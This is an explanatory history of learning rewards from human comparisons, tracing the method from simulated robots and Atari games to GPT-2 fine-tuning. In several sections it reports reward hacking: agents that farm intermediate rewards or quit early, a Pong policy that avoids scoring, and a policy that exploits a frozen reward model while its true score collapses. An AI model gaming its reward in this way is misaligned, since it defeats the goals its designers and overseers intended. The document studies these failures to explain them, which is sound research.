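# How preference learning moved from simulated robots to language models and back

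## Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference learning trains a machine from judgments of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". A rater, usually a person, looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A program collects many such choices, fits a numerical score that would explain them, and then trains the machine to earn a high score. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people have encountered through chatbots. The method was developed on simulated robots, and engineers now also apply it to large robot models.

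### Reinforcement learning, with a robot and a poem

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. The Hopper, for example, is a one-legged robot that exists only in a physics simulator. Its *state* at each instant consists of the body's height and tilt, the joint angles, and the speeds of all of these. The robot then takes an *action*, in this case three torques, one per joint. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, today a neural network. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. If the task is to hop forwards, the reward can be forward speed. One full attempt is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

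Many systems give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives *h* steps into the attempt by $\gamma^h$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1 on each of the first three steps give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and with $\gamma = 1$ they give 3. In the standard formal model, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out this model in full.

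The same vocabulary applies to text, though a little awkwardly. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Suppose someone asks it for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The state is the request plus the words so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and the finished poem completes the trajectory. But nobody has a sensible reward for each individual word. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual solution, which is to treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, and to give that response one score. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the response, so there are no future rewards to discount and $\gamma$ is 1. Unlike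 the Hopper's policy, which only flails at first, the language model can already write when this training begins.

### Goals that nobody can write down

All of this presumes that somebody supplies the reward. For hopping forwards that is easy. For a backflip it isn't, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the formula that its researchers came up with for the Hopper:

$$\text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

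Here *backroll* is the speed of backward rotation, *backslide* is backward speed, and *vel_act* is the sum of torque times joint speed. The researchers took two hours to write the formula. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained from about 900 comparisons, which took a person under an hour. It is easier to recognise a backflip than to decide whether height should count for 0.3 or 0.4. The test was limited to one behaviour and one rival formula, and the judgments came from the researchers themselves, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues acknowledge in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

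A hand-written reward can cause worse problems than inelegant behavior. Kaufmann and colleagues give several examples, including game-playing agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. In both cases, the policy did increase the reward its designers had specified.

One could instead show the machine what to do, but performing a task is harder than judging how well it was done. Demonstration fails when people cannot perform the task, and few people can control a many-jointed body quite unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that methods which infer a reward from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator.

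The goldfish poem is the same problem in text. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for the poem, printed both results, and asked the reader which was better. The poems can't be checked against a correct answer, as a reply to "Who is president of the United States?" can. Readers will still prefer one of them, and a program can record that preference.

### Why compare and not score

The obvious alternative to comparisons is to ask for scores, such as marks out of ten. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) lay out the argument that scores should, in theory, be better. A score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit, and sorting the scores also gives the comparisons.

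They then tested it in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare pairs. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Direct comparison had the lower error in all seven experiments. The difference was small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%) and much larger for distances between cities (17% against 46%). Taglines and search results have no true answer, so "error" in those two experiments means disagreement between raters. Comparing was also faster in every experiment. The median participant spent 144 seconds comparing passages by their number of spelling mistakes and 525 seconds counting them. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting.

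Their two groups were different people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both compare and rate the same pictures. They used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category judging five aspects of quality. On a scale where 1 means that all experts produce the same ranking, agreement was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons per aspect and only 50 ratings, so the comparisons had far more data behind them, but the advantage remained when the researchers reran the analysis with equal numbers of judgments.

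Raters can also agree often because the pairs are easy to compare. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters agreed on 95% of comparisons on average, but in many of those pairs one caption fitted its image far better than the other did.

Comparisons are quicker than ratings and usually more consistent, but they don't show how good each item is. A rater who prefers A to B may think both are bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore still needed ratings to anchor their ranking to the one-to-five scale. When they removed those anchors, the average gap between two methods of turning comparisons into scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points. The mathematics of learning a reward from comparisons has the same limitation.

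### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula for turning choices into scores dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it as a model of paired comparisons. Give each item a positive strength $p$; then item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, and the formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

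Only the difference between the scores matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, where the gap in points between two players determines their predicted chances of winning.

To apply this to a robot, Christiano and colleagues cut trajectories into *segments*, short stretches that a rater watches as clips, and score each clip by the sum of its rewards, called its *partial return*. If one clip's rewards sum to 3 and the other's to 1, the strengths are $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$. Since 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7) is about 0.88, the formula predicts that a rater will pick the first clip 88 times in 100. If the sums are equal, it predicts 50 times in 100. The formula therefore allows for human error, and for more of it when the sums are close. People may not judge clips by summed reward, however, and in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell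 and colleagues (2022) argue for regret instead, a measure of how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

At the start, of course, nobody knows the rewards. A *reward model*, a neural network that takes in what the robot observes and does and puts out a number, has to supply them, and its first outputs are arbitrary. For each pair of clips the program sums the outputs over each clip, computes the probability $P$ from the formula, and compares it with what the rater chose. The measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

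$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the rater picked the first clip, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the clips' predicted rewards sum to 3 and 1, a vote for the first clip adds 0.13 to the total and a vote for the second adds 2.13. Training adjusts the network to lower the total, which raises the predicted reward of the winning clip and lowers that of the loser. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the formula gave the other result, so it is about seven times as large after a vote for the second clip as after a vote for the first (0.88 against 0.12).

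The rater never says which moments made a clip better. The network can still learn a reward for each step, because similar moments recur in many clips, some of which raters prefer and some of which they reject.

For text, Lambert describes a reward model made by adding one small layer to a language model. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The loss is the same, except that the scores for the chosen and rejected responses replace the two sums.

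Once there is a reward model, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy, using the model's output as the reward. The two phases can alternate, so that raters keep judging new behaviour as the policy improves. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained to predict comparisons but then used to train a policy, which can turn out worse than the model's fit would suggest.

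### The missing zero

The algebra already contains one case of this. Add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. The sum over a clip of $k$ steps goes up by $kc$, and if both clips have $k$ steps, the difference between them stays where it was. Two 25-step clips with sums of 3 and 1 become, with 1 added per step, 28 and 26, and the probability is still 0.88. No number of comparisons will reveal $c$. (Equal length is essential here. Had the second clip been 20 steps long, the sums would be 28 and 21 and the probability above 0.999.)

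Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm if all attempts at the task last equally long, because every return shifts by the same amount. It matters when the policy can affect how long an attempt lasts. For example, suppose a robot has to reach a door and gets −1 per step until it arrives. A 10-step route returns −10 and beats a 50-step route, which returns −50. If every step earns 2 more, the short route returns 10 and the long one 50, so the best policy is to wander about for as long as possible. Both reward functions explain comparisons of equal-length clips equally well. Subtracting a constant can make it attractive to end the attempt at once, much like the agents that quit their game early.

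Knox and colleagues prove that when attempts can differ in length, the summed-reward model is not guaranteed to recover a reward function with the correct optimal policies, even from unlimited comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests fixing this by treating a finished attempt as continuing forever in a final state whose reward is exactly 0. Clips that run past the finish would then supply the missing zero point for the reward scale.

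Comparisons don't determine what constant is added to a learned reward, and that constant can affect behavior when attempts vary in length. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in their robot tasks by penalizing the robot for falling over and letting the attempt continue. Their stated reason was unrelated to the constant. Ending an attempt at a fall reveals that falling is bad, and they wanted human judgments to be the only guidance. To fix the constant, they also shifted the learned rewards to average zero.

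The problem mostly goes away in text, because a response gets one score however long it is, so adding a constant to every score changes all returns by the same amount. It comes back wherever rewards arrive step by step and the policy decides when to stop, as is normal for a robot doing a job.

### Three settings and three assumptions

Preference learning has had three main settings. The first was simulated robots and video games, from 2011, with the move to large neural networks in 2017. The second was text. Lambert dates the move to language models to 2019–2022, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from general language tasks in 2019 through summarisation in 2020 to the chatbots of 2022. The third, since about the mid-2020s, is the robot foundation model, a large model pretrained on data from many robots and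 tasks, which engineers then adapt to a particular job.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick warn that assumptions left over from an earlier technology can become blind spots in a later one. Three assumptions from the 2017 experiments are worth following through all the settings. The first is short segments, since every clip lasted between one and two seconds. The second is non-expert raters. Most of the judgments in the main experiments came from contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task and took three to five seconds per answer. The third is a *Markovian reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. Christiano and colleagues relaxed this assumption in their Atari experiments, where the reward model took in the last four observations, and they noted that a reward could in principle depend on the whole sequence.

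## From hand-coded features to Atari and simulated robots, 2011–2018

### Whole trajectories and scripted experts

The early robotics work dealt with machines whose designers knew what they wanted from a group but not from any one member. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms in mind, where many small, unreliable robots work together on a task such as exploring an arena. Nobody knows what reward one robot should get at a given moment, and an expert can hardly demonstrate the behaviour by acting as one of the robots. But an expert can watch the robots and say whether this attempt was better than the last one.

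So the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program fits a score to the rankings, and the robot uses that score to search for a new policy worth showing. The expert judged whole trajectories, 2,000 time steps long in one experiment, and the program needed a compact description of each. It sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar readings and recorded the fraction of time $u_i$ that the trajectory spent in each cluster $i$. The score was a weighted sum,

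$$J(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i,$$

and fitting it meant finding small weights $w_i$ that put every preferred trajectory at least one point above its rival, with a penalty for each shortfall. In one test a robot with eight infrared sensors had to cross a maze. Akrour and colleagues report that it arrived after showing the expert 39 policies on average, against 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly, without a learned score. The "expert" was a script that checked how close the robot came to the goal, and although the whole point was to do without a simulator, the experiments ran in one.

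Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, then tried to save the expert's time by choosing demonstrations more carefully. Many sets of weights fit the rankings collected so far, and some would place a candidate trajectory above the current best while others would place it below. The program favours the candidate for which the winner of that comparison has the highest expected score. The two test problems were driving an underpowered car out of a valley and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both, the method needed about 15 comparisons to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration and so starts with far more information. Scripts again simulated the expert. In the cancer problem, the script chose the patient who ended twelve months of treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and drug toxicity.

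Christiano and colleagues later described this line of work as relying on hand-coded features. That is a little unfair to these two papers, because the clusters came from the robot's own log. But the number of clusters grows exponentially as they get finer, so while eight sensors and two motors gave fewer than a thousand, camera images would have given far too many.

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues picked features by hand for one task, balancing a pole on a cart, but their main concern was that experts make mistakes. They assumed that an expert never errs when the true scores differ by more than a threshold $\delta$. Below the threshold, the expert picks a demonstration that is better by $z$ with probability $(\delta+z)/2\delta$, so a gap of half the threshold gives 75% and a tie gives 50%. The program is not given $\delta$ and relies on an assumed upper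 limit. In a small grid world with simulated experts, setting this limit too high made the same expert err more often, because the overcautious program learned slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations that were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tried the method on a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. It learned to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, after about 10 comparisons in a version of the task with 13 states and 24 in a version with 20.

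### Actions, snippets and resettable states

In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues compared actions instead of whole trajectories. They argued that numerical rewards are often unavailable or arbitrary, such as the number a medical simulator assigns to a patient's death. In their method, the program starts from a given state, tries each available action, follows the current policy to the end of the attempt, and ranks the actions by how the attempts turn out. This requires returning to the same state once per action, which is easy in a simulator but nearly impossible with a physical robot.

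Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli shortened the demonstrations to snippets in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, reasoning that an expert can take in a short run more easily than a long one. Most snippets lasted 10 or 20 steps, but those from a bicycle simulator with a very fine time scale lasted 300, or a few seconds of riding. The snippets were already close to the clips of 2017, but the two in a pair had to begin in the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start in any state and a list of sensible starting states. For the bicycle, the researchers used only positions near balance, because most random positions lead to a crash whatever the rider does, and comparing two unavoidable crashes gives no useful information.

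They didn't learn a reward, either. They assumed that the expert has a target policy and prefers the snippet that looks more like what this policy would have done. The experts were scripts with hand-designed target policies. To choose questions, the program drew two policies that fitted the answers so far and looked for a starting state from which they would behave differently. A slower variant picked the question whose answer was expected to change its estimate of the target policy the most. On the underpowered car, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by the slower variant. On the bicycle and a two-link robot gymnast, choosing questions hardly helped.

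In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a more advanced way to choose questions, for driving. Their program generates new trajectories for each question and chooses the question expected to eliminate the largest volume of the space of candidate reward functions. This found the desired reward faster than choosing questions without such a criterion or without generating new trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues also ran a study with real people, which most earlier work had not done.

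Akrour and colleagues ended their first two papers by noting that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of one fragment of it.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues based their whole method on short clips. They also did not rely on resets, so the two clips in a comparison generally began in different situations. This makes comparisons harder to interpret, since one robot may look better only because it had a better start. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, instead of a weighted sum of features. Because the clips were short, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work with less than ten times as much human time.

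The system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves it, using the reward model's output in place of the true reward. That output changes as the reward model learns, so behaviour that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one. The researchers therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had coped with changing rewards before. These algorithms adjust the policy directly towards actions that turned out well. The second process takes pairs of clips from the new trajectories and sends them to a rater, who can answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest. The third process keeps refitting the reward model to the stored answers, using the method from the previous section, and passes the latest version back to the policy.

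Requests for comparisons were most frequent at the start of training. For the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons showed a policy that was still acting at random. The rate of requests then fell to half its initial value after two million time steps and a quarter after six million. This schedule was meant to produce a decent reward model early while leaving some comparisons for behaviour that the policy had yet to discover. In the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

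The system used three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the answers, and the policy received the average of their rescaled outputs. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the winner of each pair, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This method is similar to the disagreement test that Wilson and colleagues had used, but takes less computation.

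The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives a clip probability $P$ of winning, the program trains on

$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious, and the plain formula doesn't allow for that. Suppose the predicted rewards of two clips sum to 10 and 1, and the rater picks the second clip. The plain formula gives that choice a probability of about 0.0001, which adds 9.0 to the loss. With the allowance for random answers, the probability is 0.05 and the loss is 3.0. No single answer can add more than that, which limits how much one mistake can change the reward model.

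### What the contractors were looking for

The contractors who did most of the rating knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in the clip, regardless of how the robot had got into its situation. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes, since short clips of an unfamiliar game can be confusing.

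The contractors had short but quite specific guidance for each robot. They were to judge the Hopper by how far it moved to the right, and to look at height in a near tie. The Reacher is an arm that should keep its tip near a red dot. Contractors were to rate a clip where the tip was close for half the time and far away for the other half as worse than one where it stayed at a middling distance throughout. A sum of per-step rewards can reproduce that rule only if doubling the distance more than doubles the penalty.

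Someone had already written these tasks down in English, with priorities and tie-breakers. The researchers chose them because the simulator also had a numerical reward, which they could hide from the learning system and use to measure the result. They could also replace the rater with a script, or *oracle*, that always picked the clip with more true reward, to see how much human judgment helped or hurt.

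### 700 comparisons for a robot, 5,500 for a game

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. With 700 human or synthetic comparisons, training on the learned reward nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight, though it was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behavior that usually comes before a high reward.

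Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as an oracle's and equally useful. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, human feedback worked much better than the oracle's. People had been told to prioritize standing upright, which helped the robot learn to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. These results are encouraging, but the data are limited. Each human curve comes from a single run, while each of the others comes from five, and an author supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks (Reacher and the two-legged Cheetah) because time was short.

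Some changes to the tasks, described in an appendix, made the comparison between human feedback and the true reward fairer. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques at the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because raters can't see torque in a video. That is sensible in a simulator, but on a real robot high torque wears out motors and drains the battery, and a rater watching clips would miss it there too. The researchers also stopped ending attempts when a robot fell over. In Atari, they hid lost lives and finished games from the learning system, which therefore treated play as one continuous game.

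Atari was harder. The experiments covered seven games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. The program blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't read it. With 3,300 oracle labels, the system already matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning.

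Training on human labels generally worked as well as training on the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer oracle labels. Contractors made errors, disagreed with one another, and worked in bursts, so that many labels covered the same narrow stage of play. On Q\*bert, where clips are confusing, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score with the same algorithm. An untrained policy drives at random and almost never overtakes another car, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

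An Atari run cost only about $25 in computing, and 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage. Raters also saw very little of the play. They compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, a total of 275,000 steps out of 50 million.

Besides the Hopper's backflip, the researchers taught the Cheetah to run on one leg with 800 comparisons and a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. They again gave the feedback themselves. The car stayed level for much of the game but faltered when the background changed. None of these behaviours had a ready-made reward, so the only way to check success was to watch the videos.

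### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained with oracle labels. The most memorable failure came from gathering all the labels at the start. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys of repeated moves. The reward model was trained only on early play and captured only part of the true reward, and the policy then optimized that part in situations the labels did not cover. They conclude that human feedback has to continue throughout training.

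Replacing the clips with single frames also hurt performance on the simulated robots, and matching the results from clips would have taken far more comparisons. The researchers couldn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several frames at once. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, while beyond a certain length their time grew with the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip in that second range, which was one to two seconds. They based this length on how long raters took to judge these simulations, so there's no reason to expect it to suit a robot folding laundry.

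Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The oracle gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Scores contain strictly more information than comparisons, yet they worked much worse on the robots. Rewards there vary widely in size, so the exact number is hard to predict, whereas a comparison requires predicting only which of two totals is larger. On Atari, where the program reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither approach won consistently. The test involved no people, so its results concern only what is easy for a network to learn. The researchers reported from experience that people compare clips more consistently than they score them, but did not measure this.

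On some tasks, asking about the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed worked less well than asking about pairs chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues call their criterion a crude approximation. An ideal criterion would measure how much an answer will improve the policy, and disagreement among three networks is at best a rough guide to that.

### Demonstrations first, preferences second

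Comparisons are only useful if some of the clips show behaviour worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that moves at random almost never scores, so nearly every pair of early clips is a tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed this by having a person play first to provide demonstrations. They used six of the seven earlier games, leaving out Space Invaders because they lacked demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, which are notoriously hard to explore.

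An expert games tester played each Atari game three to nine times. The policy first learned to imitate this play. Then it played by itself, and a rater (usually an oracle) compared 500 pairs of its clips. In some versions, the program added 1,000 comparisons without a rater by pairing each of those clips with one from the expert and marking the expert's clip as better. After training a reward model on these comparisons, the system alternated between reinforcement learning and further comparisons, up to 6,800 in total. Labeling that many would take about nine hours at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 an hour.

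Training on both demonstrations and preferences beat pure imitation in most games. Ibarz and colleagues count seven of the nine in their abstract and all but Private Eye in their results. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations added little where exploration was easy, and they hurt performance on Enduro because the expert wasn't very good at it and the policy kept imitating the expert's play. The trained policy outplayed the human on Enduro and Pong, which Ibarz and colleagues call superhuman, though the human was not especially good at Pong and lost by eight points on average. On Montezuma's Revenge, the expert averaged about 33,000 points and the best setup about 3,000.

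The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made a surprisingly large difference, so a bad final score is weak evidence that the reward model was bad. Ibarz and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. With preferences alone, their system scored 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 system with oracle labels had scored zero. On BeamRider, it scored 3,000, while the 2017 system had scored 10,000.

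Human raters fared worse than in 2017. They beat the oracle only on BeamRider, did about as well in most games, and did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, which did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest of the gap came from raters trying to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the paddle hit the ball, so the reward model learned to reward hits more than points, and the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the resulting policy avoided doing almost anything. Raters had also rewarded apparent progress on the Ant and in Enduro, where it helped. This works when the progress leads towards the goal, but raters can't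 always tell from a 1.7-second clip whether it does.

Even when an oracle provides the labels, a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and the label is the same in both cases. The reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to link the values in between. In Seaquest, it never properly learned how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies. The continuous version of the game, carried over from 2017, made this worse. The penalty for running out of air was smaller than the value of the extra shooting time, so the agent never learned to surface.

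Ibarz and colleagues also tried choosing questions by how much an ensemble disagreed on them. This did no better than random choice and slowed down the updates, so they dropped both the ensemble and the selection. Together with the mixed results of 2017 and of Wilson and colleagues, this suggests that choosing questions by disagreement is optional at best, at least for small neural networks learning from a few thousand labels.

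In their most worrying experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from their best run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than one trained while the reward model was still learning, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, a failure known as *reward hacking*. When the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy, such behaviour soon appears in the clips and raters can mark it down. Similar drops occurred during normal training, especially when labels were noisy, but they were temporary. The lasting ones occurred only after the feedback had stopped.

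## How the method was adapted to language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues moved preference learning from games and simulated robots to text, less than a year after the 2018 follow-up study on Atari games. Of that team, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had also worked on the 2017 experiments, and Amodei and Geoffrey Irving had worked on the 2018 study.

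### Why text

Games and simulated robots were convenient stand-ins for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Ziegler and colleagues argue that people will probably need language to explain complicated goals to machines in the real world. Some proposals for supervising very capable systems also depend on language. In *debate*, for example, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, adds that a reward learned from people can include criteria such as "don't lie".

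Researchers also had a practical reason to train language models on human preferences. They usually adapted the models by training them to imitate human-written examples, which doesn't teach a model to correct the mistakes it makes when it writes by itself. Reinforcement learning can, but it needs a reward, and the available formulas for calculating one were poor. The standard formula for summaries, ROUGE, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. A bad summary can still share many words with a good one, and earlier researchers had found that training a model to raise its ROUGE score could make its summaries worse.

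### Other ancestors

Researchers developed the method for simple simulated robots and Atari games and then applied it to language, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. This usual history is accurate, but it omits *learning to rank*, the research that taught search engines to order results using people's judgments or clicks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trace their reward model to that research. They describe the robot and Atari experiments only as "a related line of research", although Christiano led their team.

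Machine translation researchers also tried learning from ratings. Nguyen, Daumé III and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, found that a translation system improved when trained on simulated ratings, even with errors added to imitate human raters. Real ratings were harder to use. In one online shop, 148,000 five-star ratings of translated product titles had produced disappointing results, and the researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, therefore studied how to collect more reliable feedback and how well a learned reward could approximate it.

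The KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting version, was adapted to text from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, so they used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. They also penalised it for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network, so that it would retain what it had learned from real melodies. Listeners found the results significantly more pleasing. The researchers credit the penalty to work in control theory from 2007 onwards.

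In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to chatbots. They computed rewards from how people reacted, including the sentiment of their replies and how long they kept chatting. They argued that asking users to press a button to show their preferences does not scale. The assistants of 2022 still relied on people pressing buttons. Ziegler and colleagues cite both papers as the source of their penalty.

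At about the same time, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from a system trained on this reward to those from a system trained on ROUGE. One preference-learning system for summarisation was called APRIL, the same name as the 2012 robot program.

So the robot work was one ancestor among several. Its clearest contribution was the full cycle of comparisons, reward model and policy training.

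### From clips to continuations

The same procedure looked rather different once the outputs were text.

| | Robots and Atari, 2017 | Text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Physics simulator or video game | A book excerpt, Reddit post or news article, plus the words written so far |
| Action | Joint torques or game controls | The next token, from a vocabulary of 50,257 |
| Policy at the start | Random network | GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters |
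| Options per question | Two clips of one to two seconds | Four continuations of up to 24 tokens, or four summaries of up to 75 |
| Where the options begin | Usually in different situations | After the same text |
| Learned reward | At every step | Once, for the whole continuation or summary |
| Human comparisons | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | 5,000 per writing style, up to 60,000 per summarisation task |

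The most important change was probably the starting policy. In 2017, a quarter of the robot comparisons were of behavior from a policy that was still acting at random. GPT-2 could already write, so raters compared passages that made some sense from the start, and their choices only had to steer the model towards one kind of writing. The reward model also began as a copy of the language model, so it contained a good deal of information about language before it was trained on any human choices.

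Training can also damage a policy that starts out competent. Without the KL penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly". With the penalty, text stayed fluent even when the reward was badly wrong. In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training favored low-scoring text that was still close to normal English. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

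Using text also removed a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues had accepted, which was that the two clips in a pair usually began in different situations. A program can give a language model the same opening repeatedly, so an easier start cannot explain why one continuation is better than another.

Ziegler and colleagues showed four options at a time because reading the opening takes effort, and a rater who has read it once may as well judge several continuations. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula accordingly. If the options have scores $r_0$ to $r_3$, the predicted probability that the rater picks option $b$ is

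$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Training raises the probability of the options that raters picked. Each choice places one option above the other three but doesn't rank those three.

The researchers had first tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model improved and they got used to better text. This is more direct evidence for using comparisons instead of ratings than the 2017 study had offered, though the researchers describe it from experience and give no figures.

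### 5,000 choices for a style

In the simpler experiments, the model continued excerpts from novels. Raters picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a constable at a police station. One of the original model's continuations began with a polite request to speak to the police officer. A continuation from the model trained for positive sentiment began "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them".

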